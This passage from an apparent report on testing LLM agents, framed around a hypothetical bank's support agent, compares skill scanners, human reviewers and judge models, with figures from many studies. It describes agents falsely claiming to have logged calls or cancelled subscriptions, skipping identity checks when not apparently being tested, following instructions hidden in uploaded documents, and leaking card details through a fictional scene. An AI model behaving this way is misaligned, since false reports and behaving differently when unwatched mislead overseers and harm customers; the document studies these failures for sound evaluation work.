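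False alarms matter more when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 100 skills in a collection of 10,000 are malicious. At the rates that Truong-Le and colleagues measured, Cisco's default setting would catch about 91 of them and flag about 5,400 harmless skills. The sandbox system would catch 85 and flag about 825 harmless ones, so even with this better system, a person would face nearly ten false alarms for every malicious skill caught. These estimates are rough because the test included only 60 harmless skills.

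A scanner's results also depend heavily on its settings and the test collection. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local configuration of Cisco's scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, caught 55% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless ones. Neither would be much use to the bank as its only check.

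Running several scanners doesn't settle whether a skill is safe, because they often disagree. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills in a public registry. Of the skills flagged in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), 82% were flagged by only one of three scanners. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which is best known for detecting malware, flagged 73% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious, while SkillSpector raised warnings for only 7% of them. SkillSpector raised warnings much more often for skills that the registry considered suspicious but not malicious. A bank that accepted only unanimous verdicts would miss most of what each scanner is good at finding.

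### What a check before the run can't see

Fault 4, the instruction hidden in a customer's document, doesn't exist until the customer uploads the document, so the check can't find it, though it can detect that the bank's agent receives documents without a label. Other problems also arise only during the run. Huo and colleagues point out that tools return incomplete or unexpected results, and that one early misunderstanding can spread through the steps that follow. Many agents also summarise their context when it grows too long, so a rule that was present during the check may have disappeared by turn 40.

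Some scanners read only part of the material, so they miss dangers that are present from the start. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan, a tool that mainly reads descriptions, detected four of 120 malicious servers. It also had to start each server to scan it, so any hostile start-up code could run before the scan finished.

A context check also doesn't cover the model's own tendencies. If the bank replaced only its model, its context would stay the same, but Fan and colleagues found that different models respond very differently to the same defective skill. Even if the bank's instructions clearly require an identity check and a log entry, the agent may skip the check when nothing suggests it is being tested (fault 5) or claim to have made a log entry when it hasn't (fault 2).

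Faults that arise between two sound parts are hard to see. Mason's readers found one in Google's Gemini CLI. One tool saves a user's preferences, while a separate prompt condenses long conversations into a fixed format with no place for them, so Mason concludes that the agent loses the preferences whenever it condenses a conversation. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of tools on 100 MCP servers. A scanner designed to follow such chains found 19 vulnerabilities, which the researchers reproduced in a sandbox. A language model alone found six of these. Another scanner, which compared each tool only with its own description, made two reports, both false alarms.

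Checking combinations of blocks is difficult because there are so many. A prompt with 56 blocks has 1,540 possible pairs and 27,720 possible groups of three. Suppose the bank's identity tool accepts a date of birth as proof, and its appointment tool displays the customer's date of birth on the assumption that the customer's identity has already been checked. Both tool descriptions are accurate, but a stranger who asks about an appointment first can learn the date of birth and use it to pass the identity check.

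## The case for human review, and where reviewers should sit

Suppose the bank learns that its appointment tool reveals customers' dates of birth to strangers. It can fix the tool, or it can stop accepting a date of birth as proof of identity. The second option is safer but will shut out some genuine customers. Software can describe this choice, but someone at the bank has to make it and answer to customers and regulators if it goes wrong.

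People who favour human review argue that testing is full of decisions about which trade-offs are acceptable. In one of Bousetouane's runs from June 2026, a financial adviser agent scored about 9 out of 10 for both safety and resisting manipulation. But it failed to complete a legitimate payment request connected with hospice care, and scored 4 for task success. A fraud department might accept that failure for the sake of caution, but a family waiting for the payment would not.

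People's standards can also change while they watch an agent work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company using a web-browsing agent, and found that the employees' idea of a correct result often changed during the task. A test written in advance can't capture how its author would judge the result after seeing it.

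*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Views differ on when people should apply their judgement.

### Four places for a reviewer

A bank could have a person judge every run. The best argument for this is that no software decides what the reviewer sees, so the reviewer might notice even a fault that nobody has described. But it is slow. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours to annotate one trace from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. At that rate, a reviewer could annotate 20 traces in a 40-hour week.

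A person could instead watch the agent as it works and step in to prevent harm that someone reading the trace would only discover afterwards. Magentic-UI, the agent in Grunde-McLaughlin's study, requests approval before it takes an irreversible action and lets the user take over the browser. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to decide which actions need approval beforehand, which need review afterwards, and which the agent can take alone. The bank might require approval for any refund above $50.

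People who passively monitor an automated system can lose track of what it is doing, and are then less able to intervene. This is Bousetouane's summary of a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris of what they called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a recent comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

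In the third arrangement, people review only the cases that software flags. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work this could save. It tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and any answer below a threshold would go to a clinician. Claude Sonnet 5 alone answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. If a clinician reviewed the 29.6% of cases where it was least confident, their combined accuracy would be an estimated 85.6%. GPT-5.4 was just as accurate alone, but its confidence was a poorer guide to its mistakes, so a clinician would need to review 39.2% of its cases to meet the same reliability target of 76%.

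No clinician reviewed these cases; Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a review would give the right answer 90% of the time. At 80%, nine of the 16 systems would need a clinician to review every case to meet the target, compared with one at 90%. The saving therefore depends on how good the reviewers are. Reviewers also never see the mistakes that the agent makes confidently.

Bousetouane's "Human-on-the-Bridge" moves experts to the start of the process. They write the traps, the judges' instructions, the scoring guidelines and the audit rules, and the harness applies these to every version of the agent. A day that a fraud specialist spends writing traps helps test every later release, whereas a day spent reading traces mostly helps with the version that produced them. Experts still review sensitive cases, so in practice this arrangement includes some review of flagged runs.

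### When writing the tests in advance pays off

Bousetouane gives a simple cost model for this arrangement. Reviewing *N* runs in full costs *N × C_h*, where *C_h* is the cost of a full human review. Human-on-the-Bridge costs

*C_c + N × C_e + r × N × C_r*

where *C_c* is the one-time cost of writing the traps and rules, *C_e* is the cost of an automated run, *r* is the share of runs that the harness flags, and *C_r* is the cost of reviewing a flagged run. The two totals are equal when

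*N\* = C_c / (C_h − C_e − r × C_r)*

Suppose the bank pays $20,000 for the traps and rules. A full review costs $400, an automated run costs $10, and reviewing a flagged run costs $200. If the harness flags 15% of runs, each automated run saves an average of 400 − 10 − 0.15 × 200 = $360 compared with a full review. The bank recovers its $20,000 by the 56th run, since 20,000 / 360 is about 55.6.

The model leaves out the work of updating traps as they go out of date. It also leaves out failures that the harness may miss but a full human review would have caught. The table adds each of these to the invented figures separately, then shows what happens when the harness flags more runs and each flagged run takes as long to review as an unflagged one.

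| Change to the example | Saving per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $360 | 56 |
| Upkeep of $3,000 a month, at 20 runs a month | $210 | 96 |
| One extra missed failure per 100 runs, costing $10,000 | $260 | 77 |
| Half of runs flagged, at $400 per review | $190 | 106 |
| 90% of runs flagged, at $400 per review | $30 | 667 |

With that upkeep, a bank would never recover its money if it did eight runs a month or fewer, or if its harness flagged more than 97.5% of runs at $400 per review. At the original $200 per review, the bank would save money even if the harness flagged every run, so the result depends heavily on whether flagged cases are quicker to review. They may be, since Pisupati and colleagues report that experts took 20 to 30 minutes per trace when they only had to assess the errors that a judge model had flagged. Those were customer service and data analysis tasks,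 though, so the two-hour figure for software repairs is only a rough comparison.

Another assumption in the model is that the bank would otherwise review every run in full. If the bank instead had experts read a random tenth of its runs, it would pay an average of $40 per run. The harness costs the same per run after the initial $20,000 ($10 for the run and $30 for flagged cases), so it would never become cheaper. The bank would have to justify the harness by the extra failures it finds.

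### How often reviewers agree

A full review is worth $400 only if the reviewer's verdict is reliable. One way to test this is to have a second reviewer judge the same trace and see whether they agree. The results vary. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two specialists judged 216 agent traces, each against a safety criterion written for that case, and agreed on 210 (97%). In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether an agent had respected its authority and safety boundaries over four turns, and agreed on 128 of 160 traces (80%).

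Paid crowdworkers did much worse in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where 53 transcripts had two annotators each. On one part of the questionnaire, the annotators agreed 76% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.14. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because most of the answers were the same.

These studies are hard to compare because their tasks and annotators differ, but within a single study, the same annotators agree more on some questions than on others. Annotators in *AgentBoundary* (2026) agreed 98.6% of the time about whether an agent had misused a tool, but 49.6% of the time about how helpful it had been on a four-point scale. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on where a risk came from and what harm it could cause, but only 60–72% of the time on how the agent had gone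 wrong. Likewise, in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), annotators could settle a contradiction between a research agent's report and its code more easily than a question about the quality of the agent's thinking.

People therefore agree most on faults that a fixed rule can often detect without them. On harder questions, disagreement may mean that the case is ambiguous. That is a reason to name someone who will decide, but also not to treat one expert's opinion as the correct answer.

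### What reviewers miss

Two reviewers can also agree because both have missed the same fault. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

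The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Only 12 people took part in each study, so these results are tentative.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found the same overconfidence in 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Some of the agent's code passed all the provided checks but contained a defect. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

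Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants with more programming skill found more defects, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

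A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after the failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks, but it fits what Endsley and Kiris found about monitoring.

The direct evidence on fatigue comes from people who label short texts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators increasingly repeated the same label several times in a row as the work went on, and agreement fell most in the later batches. Annotators of political tweets for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reported that the quality of their work dropped significantly after two hours, which is about how long it takes to annotate one SWE-bench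 trace.

### Deference to the machine's verdict

Reviewers often see a model's verdict before they give their own, and this can influence them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels moved towards a model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task. It left open whether experts would be less influenced. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls the extreme case the "rubber-stamp effect" and warns that tired reviewers come to approve whatever the model decided.

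High agreement between reviewers can be less reassuring when they start from the same draft. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators reviewed each failed trace of a coding agent, and their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, depending on the question. But both had started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. They may have agreed because the draft was right, or because both relied on it.

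Blind double review avoids this problem. Two people judge the same trace without seeing each other's verdict or the machine's, and a third settles any disagreement. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used this design to assess phone-using agents, and also hid which model had produced each output. The bank could hardly review every run this way, but it could review a sample. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had a second person label 30% of the traces from three agents, and required labelers to cite the steps that supported each label.

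For the remaining cases, the bank can at least have the reviewer read the trace and the relevant rule, then record a verdict and the turns that support it, before seeing the judge model's verdict. If the reviewer then changes the verdict, the software keeps both versions so the bank can see how often its reviewers defer to the model. The argument for this order rests mainly on studies of text labelling, and it is uncertain how much the order improves the review of agent traces.

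The bank can also test its reviewers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests planting wrong machine labels and rewarding the people who catch them. If the bank plants 20 traces with known faults and a reviewer approves eight, it can roughly estimate how often that reviewer misses faults. That gives it a better figure than an assumed 90% for a calculation like that of Chatrath and colleagues. Planted faults might also keep reviewers alert, if visible failures have the effect that Dissanayake and colleagues observed.

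### Do experts only test for what they expect?

One objection to Human-on-the-Bridge is that experts can write traps only for failures they have thought of. The harness will then leave the same failures untested in every release, and a long record of clean results may make the bank overconfident.

Bousetouane replies that experts can add traps to the library as new risks, regulations and incidents appear. Huo and colleagues describe how those experts could learn of incidents. Users can report unexpected behaviour, developers match each report to its trace, and domain experts also read a regular sample of traces. Experts can add a red team's successful attacks to the library in the same way.

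This reply answers much of the objection, but it works only for failures that somebody notices. A customer may well complain about a wrong refund, but a stranger who gets into someone else's account won't report it. Experts also have to keep reading traces and updating the library, and the cost model omits that work. If a bank buys a trap library so that it can stop paying experts, it will gradually lose the benefit of their earlier work.

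### What reviewers would catch in the bank's agent

Human reviewers are most useful for fault 1, the two refund limits. An expert who knows the refund policy would probably question a $180 refund, even though one passage of the agent's instructions allows it.

Human reviewers should also recognise fault 3, the card details inside a story, even when judge models disagree about whether fiction counts as disclosure. But the disclosure comes after many turns, and a tired reviewer may skim past it.

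A fixed rule is better than a human reviewer for catching Fault 2, in which the agent falsely claims that a call was logged, because many reviewers would believe the agent's statement, as the participant with the food order did.

For fault 4, the instruction hidden in a document, the timing of the review matters. A reviewer who has to approve refunds before they go out could stop one the customer never requested, provided the approval screen shows the customer's own words. If it shows only the agent's summary, the refund may look reasonable.

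Reviewers can find fault 5, the skipped identity checks, only by reading live sessions. Even then, they have to look for the check in every session they read, including those where the customer was genuine and nothing went wrong.

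## Whether a model's verdict on a trace can be trusted

The bank can't pay people to read every session, so a judge model will have to read most of them. But two judge models can reach very different verdicts on the same session. In the customer support case from Bousetouane's May experiment, the attacker asked the agent for a short scene showing a bad version of their conversation, in which a support worker gives in to pressure and confirms the customer's card details. In the scene the agent wrote, the customer asks whether the card is the Amex, and the worker replies that the renewal will go on the Amex on file tomorrow.

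The small judge model, Gemma, gave the trace 9.0 out of 10 and found no failures. It treated the scene as a teaching example with placeholders. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the same trace 6.6 and found four soft failures, on the grounds that protected billing details are still protected inside a story.

Bousetouane agrees with the larger model. That is probably right for a company that wants no card details in any reply, but the seriousness of the failure depends on whether the customer really had an Amex on file, and neither score shows this. If the agent made the card up, it wrote a scene it should have refused but leaked nothing. The small model's size may not be the only reason it missed the failure. Bousetouane's example commands limit it to 12,000 tokens of context, although he recommends at least 100,000 for auditing long conversations.

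Some developers accept errors like this to get a score for every run, and may block a release if the score is too low. Others treat each verdict as a lead for a person to follow up, as proposed in the ICML keynote. A judge can be too inaccurate for scoring but still good enough to supply leads, because a person who follows up a lead will notice a false alarm, whereas in an average score it goes unnoticed.

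### Why a strict judge may not be an accurate one

In Bousetouane's June study, models of five sizes ran the harness. The larger ones mostly gave lower scores:

| Model running the harness | Median score |
|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 7.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.25 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 6.33 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 6.70 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 6.27 |

The scores don't show that the larger judges detect more faults, because no human expert scored these runs to establish what the agents deserved. The largest judge came closest if the right median was about 6, but the smallest did if it was about 8. Bousetouane acknowledges that the scores can't establish which judge is better without a known right answer.

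The judges also read different conversations. Each model both ran the attacks and scored the results, so the larger models may have attacked more skilfully and made the agents behave worse. The mix of agents also differed between model sizes. The largest gap was in task success, where the median score fell from 8.27 with the smallest model to 5.00 with the largest. The score for avoiding invented facts fell by only half a point, so the models may disagree more about what counts as finishing a job than about what counts as inventing facts.

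A consistently lenient judge could still be useful for comparisons, because adding 1.5 points to every agent's score would still leave the better agent first. Bousetouane compared agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 with matching agents built on Opus 4.7, and the four larger judges scored the newer version higher by a median of 0.8 to 1.7 points. The smallest judge scored it lower by 0.6. That result comes from a single pair of agents and may be chance, but it is a reason to check that a judge is equally lenient towards both versions before using it to compare them.

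### Judges tested on planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoids human labels by using a simulated support desk with a script that always handles the case correctly. The test set has 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, so the right verdict on every run is known.

One judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 correct ones. A test that measured only the share of faults caught would have scored it 99%, even though its verdicts were useless for telling faulty runs from correct ones.

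A 14-billion-parameter judge did far better when Mohammadi told it to check every step. It caught 257 of the 300 faults and flagged none of the correct runs, although with only 100 correct runs its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. When the same model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it caught 61% of the faults and wrongly flagged 33 of the correct runs. Even the 61% overstates what the judge could detect, because for two thirds of the faults the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge had no way to tell them apart.

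In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise to its reply. Even the better version of the judge caught only nine of these, eight of which used the same sentence. In one run that it missed, the agent wrote "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the trace mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. Giving a judge the tool calls therefore doesn't guarantee that it will compare them with the reply. This matters to the bank because its fault 2 is very similar, with the agent claiming to have logged a call when it hasn't.

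Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had a model run the support desk itself 60 times. Fixed rules found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge caught six of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A judge may correctly mark a run as failed but blame the wrong step, so the person fixing the agent looks in the wrong place. Two benchmarks from 2025 test for this. Who&When contains 184 failed runs, and the judge has to name the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. TRAIL contains 148 runs in which people marked 841 errors.

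Judges did badly at first. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of reasoning models on this kind of task is generally below 10%. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) reports that the judges released with Who&When reached at most 14%. Newer models alone have not helped much. When Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three recent ones in *DeFA*, a judge that read the whole run in a single pass named the exact step only 15–18% of the time.

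A better procedure helped more. Deng and colleagues' method first maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back through the map. It found the exact step at fault in 49–53% of runs. But the simple judge was nearly as good for deciding where to start reading. It came within three steps of the fault in 61–73% of runs, compared with 69–72% for the new method.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, found that procedure made a larger difference on TRAIL. When GPT-5.4 read a whole run at once, people had also marked an error at 29% of the places where it reported one in research tasks, and at 7% in the longer coding tasks. When the same model judged the steps separately, with some additional checks on the whole run, the figures rose to 82% and 86%. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, an evaluation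 vendor, and tested their own framework. Their measure also doesn't count missed errors, so a judge that reported one obvious error per run and missed the rest would score very well.

The human labels in TRAIL can also be inconsistent. In one run, an agent repeatedly sent malformed input to a tool, and the annotators placed the error in the tool call at some steps and in the model's message at others. A judge that correctly identified the fault could still lose marks for placing it in a different location than the annotators did.

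Scores look much better on the newer Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues measured 68–72% for the simple judge and 76–80% for their own method. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made each failed run by planting an error in a successful run and keeping it if it then failed.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. A simple word-counting classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs from one of the benchmark's agent systems and in 95% of runs from another. It looked at each step of the agent's reasoning separately from the rest of the run, so it can't have checked whether the step was actually wrong. In the first system, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on the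 benchmark's labels scored nearly 100% on that system's runs, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error.

Judges without this training started lower, at 56–59%, but lost at most nine points, so they weren't relying on the same clue. On 55 failures from the AFTraj benchmark that agents had produced by themselves, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each named the right turn 55% of the time. If a vendor tells the bank that its judge scores 99%, the bank should ask whether the errors were planted and whether the vendor trained the judge on the same benchmark.

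None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The tests also measure whether a judge can locate an error, and a judge that does this well could still differ from the bank's experts on which errors are dangerous.

### When three judges disagree, and when they can't

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) measured how often judge models from different companies agree about safety. An automated attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, asking for things like a phishing email. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each scored every reply from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The same three models were also the targets.

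Exact agreement between judges was low. The conference version, by Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues, reports that pairs of judges gave identical scores in 41% to 60% of the 112 scored rounds. Because most scores were 1 or 2, two judges picking scores at random, at the panel's overall rates, would have matched about 38% of the time. The pair that agreed least did little better than that.

The judges mostly disagreed about whether a refusal was outright or soft, which would rarely change a release decision. All three agreed on the four conversations that counted as successful attacks. However, an attack counted only if at least two judges scored the reply 4 or 5, so a leak that only one judge noticed would not be counted. Owiredu-Ashley reports that in several rounds the panel corrected a single judge's wrong result, but no person labelled the replies, so the outvoted judge may have been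 right. The two versions of the paper also differ on whether the judges saw the whole conversation or only the latest reply, which matters for a leak that builds up over several turns.

ProofAgent's three judges are less independent than these, because they are one model with three sets of instructions. If three judges each miss 10% of failures and their misses are unrelated, a majority of them will miss a given failure only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three always miss the same failures, the majority still misses 10%, and the bank catches no more failures by paying for three judges than by paying for one.

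Mohammadi's results are closer to the second case. He ran the 14-billion-parameter judge three times on each trace, with some randomness, and took the majority verdict. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42, no run flagged the trace. Voting took three times as many runs and didn't measurably improve accuracy.

Different instructions add some variety that Mohammadi's repeated runs lacked. A judge told to look for hidden weaknesses may examine a passage that a lenient one skips. But instructions can't give a model understanding it lacks. In the Amex case, the small harness used all three personas, including the one that looks for hidden weaknesses, and still reported no failures.

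The personas also make disagreement harder to interpret. If a strict judge gives a trace 5 and a lenient one gives it 8, they may have noticed the same things and scored them differently only because of their instructions. The harness would still report lower confidence. Using models from different developers would make the judges less likely to miss the same problems, although models with similar training may still miss some of the same ones.

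### What the bank learns from 1,000 verdicts

Suppose the bank has 1,000 traces, 20 of which contain a failure. Its judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other traces.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace contains a failure | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Trace contains no failure | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge's verdicts are useful for choosing which traces to review. A person who reads the 67 flagged traces instead of all 1,000 will find 18 of the 20 failures, even though nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. But the share of traces flagged is a poor estimate of the failure rate, because it is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

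A reviewer who reads 100 of the 933 unflagged traces at random has about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the two missed failures, and would have to read about 270 for an even chance. An auditor who finds no failures in 100 unflagged traces has therefore learned very little about whether the judge misses any.

If the bank knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the overall figure. The flagged traces are the failures that the judge caught plus its false alarms:

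*flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate*

Solving for the true rate, and writing the pass rate for the share of good traces that the judge correctly passes (95% here), gives

*true rate = (flagged rate + pass rate − 1) / (catch rate + pass rate − 1)*

*= (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%*

The correction recovers the right rate, but it doesn't identify the two missed traces. It is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when failures are rare. If the bank assumes the judge wrongly flags 6% of good traces instead of 5%, its estimate falls from 2% to 0.8%. If it assumes 4%, the estimate rises to 3.1%. The catch rate matters much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 2.3%.

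Experts have to label many traces to measure the false-alarm rate that precisely. If they label 100 good traces and the judge wrongly flags five, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If it is above 6.7%, the formula gives a negative number of failures. So with a modest set of labels, the bank can learn that most flags are false alarms, but it can't tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

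### What the defenders of judge models can repair

People who use judge models at scale have several remedies for the models' mistakes. The first is a calibration set, a sample of traces that experts label so that the bank can measure how often the judge is wrong. With that measurement, the bank can make the correction above, and it would immediately notice a judge that flags everything.

Measured error rates can go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Mohammadi repeated an August test of the judge that saw only the final reply, using the same model and prompt but newer software to run the model. The judge now flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs instead of 33. In August it had caught between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault, but in October it caught only 20% to 26%. The August error rates would therefore be wrong for October verdicts,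 so a bank should keep its labelled traces and rerun the judge on them after every update.

The calibration set should also include real failures from the bank's own agent, since Mohammadi's judge did much worse on natural early stops than on planted ones. Collecting real failures is slow when they are rare; at a failure rate of 2%, experts would have to label about 1,000 random traces to find 20. They could find failures faster by labelling only the traces the judge flagged, but that sample would contain none of the failures the judge missed.

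The second remedy is to score stored traces again with a stronger judge. This revealed the Amex scene, and it is much cheaper than running every test with a large model. But somebody has to choose which traces to score again. Most people would give low priority to a trace with a score of 9.0 and no failures, so the bank should include a random sample of traces that the small judge passed. When the two judges disagree, a person still has to decide which is right.

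Fixed rules are the best remedy where they apply. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every planted fault of four types and raised no false alarms on the correct runs, at almost no cost. They missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent needlessly repeated a call instead of making a required one, or made the invented promises. A ninth rule, added afterwards to require the tools in a set order, caught all 50 runs with a repeated call. But because it required an exact sequence, it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

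Rules and judges can also measure different things under the same name. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a rule and a judge model that both check whether an agent's answer has support in the results from its tools. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because the rule accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. Cohen's kappa was only 0.09. The judge required support for every factual claim and rejected many answers that the rule accepted. If a bank replaced one check with the other, its failure rate would change even if the agent stayed the same.

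The bank can use a fixed rule to check for the false claim of a logged call, but no simple rule can determine whether a card in a story counts as a disclosure. The bank can decide that itself, add the decision to the judge's instructions, and have its experts label a few dozen such scenes, some with the customer's real card and some with an invented one. If the small judge still passes the scenes with real cards, the bank will know to send every trace containing a story to a larger judge or a person.

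## Whether a context score predicts behaviour, and what it adds to a behavioural test

Scoring the bank's context with a judge model costs much less than running a 25-turn attack. If agents with low context scores reliably behaved worse, the bank could use the score to stop a bad version early. But the bank already runs a behavioural test, so the score is worth adding only if it also predicts failures that the test misses. In July 2026 Bousetouane tested whether the score predicts behaviour in agents for customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting.

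### Three contexts for the same agents

The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Bousetouane varied only their context. The poor context had a vague role, little reference material and weak guidance on tools. The structured context had a clear role, well-described tools and documents to work from. The hardened context added rules for refusing requests, escalating cases, confirming risky actions and keeping untrusted text separate from instructions. ProofAgent Harness attacked the agents in 100 runs per domain, each 25 turns long. Its judges scored both the context and the behaviour.

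| Average per run | Poor context | Structured context | Hardened context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context score (0–10) | 4.37 | 8.08 | 8.68 |
| Overall behaviour score (0–10) | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Avoiding invented facts | 3.21 | 5.61 | 5.40 |
| Tool use | 3.46 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| Critical failures | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

Replacing the poor context with the structured one, without changing the model, cut critical failures by about two thirds. Agents with the better contexts still scored only a little above 5 out of 10 and had more than one critical failure per run.

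Bousetouane then paired each of six context criteria with the behaviour it ought to affect, and measured the correlation between the two scores across the 300 runs. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The highest correlation was 0.63, between grounding (having enough reliable reference material) and avoiding invented facts. It was 0.60 between guardrail coverage and resistance to manipulation, and 0.57 between instruction consistency and instruction following. The lowest was 0.40, between role clarity and task success. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from the context score accounts for between 16% and 40% of the variation in the behaviour score.

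### What the correlations leave open

Bousetouane calls the context score an independent predictor because it isn't used to calculate the behaviour score. This prevents one kind of circular result. But changing from a poor context to a structured one raised the scores on all seven criteria at once, along with every behaviour reported for each context, so almost any criterion will correlate with almost any behaviour.

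Bousetouane doesn't expect token efficiency, for example, to predict any single behaviour. Yet its average scores for the three contexts (5.0, 7.9 and 7.6) follow the same pattern as the averages for avoiding invented facts (3.21, 5.61 and 5.40), rising steeply and then dipping slightly. Grounding, the criterion that is supposed to predict invented facts, fits slightly less well, with averages of 5.8, 8.3 and 8.4. Three averages are too few to show which criterion predicts better, and Bousetouane doesn't report run-by-run correlations for mismatched pairs such as token efficiency and invented facts. Without them, readers can't tell whether the matched pairs correlate more strongly than the mismatched ones.

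Correlations within each condition are also missing. Suppose every context received the average grounding score for its condition, while the scores for invented facts varied randomly around the average for each condition, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each condition had the same number of runs, the correlation across all runs would be about 0.58. That is close to the reported 0.63, even though the grounding score could not distinguish better runs from worse ones within a condition.

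The 300 runs also make the evidence look larger than it is. If each domain had one context of each kind, as the description suggests, those runs covered only nine contexts.

The same harness produced both sets of scores, which could by itself make them agree. If the bank's context contains no list of overdraft fees, a judge will mark it down for grounding. When the agent later quotes a fee correctly, a judge with nothing to check it against may count the fee as invented. A smaller test in the same study, in which a documentation agent wrote a policy manual from each kind of context, gives some reason to worry about this. The manual written from the poor context scored 2 out of 10 for avoiding invented facts and the other two scored 10, but the harness's separate detector found no unsupported claims in any of them. Either the detector missed inventions in the first manual or the judges were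 penalising something else.

The comparison between the structured and hardened contexts fits the score least well. Guardrail coverage and protection against injected instructions were each rated 7.0 in the structured context and 8.7 in the hardened one, as intended. Bousetouane predicted that both increases would improve safety, but safety fell slightly and critical failures became a little more common.

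Bousetouane replies that extra rules make an agent more cautious, so it completes fewer tasks and uses its tools less in borderline cases. On this view, the result shows a trade-off and doesn't count against the context score. This could explain the drop in tool use, but greater caution should have raised the safety score. The differences are small and have no reported margins of error, so the two contexts may have been equally good. In that case, the hardened context's higher context score didn't correspond to any difference in behaviour.

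### Evidence from other researchers

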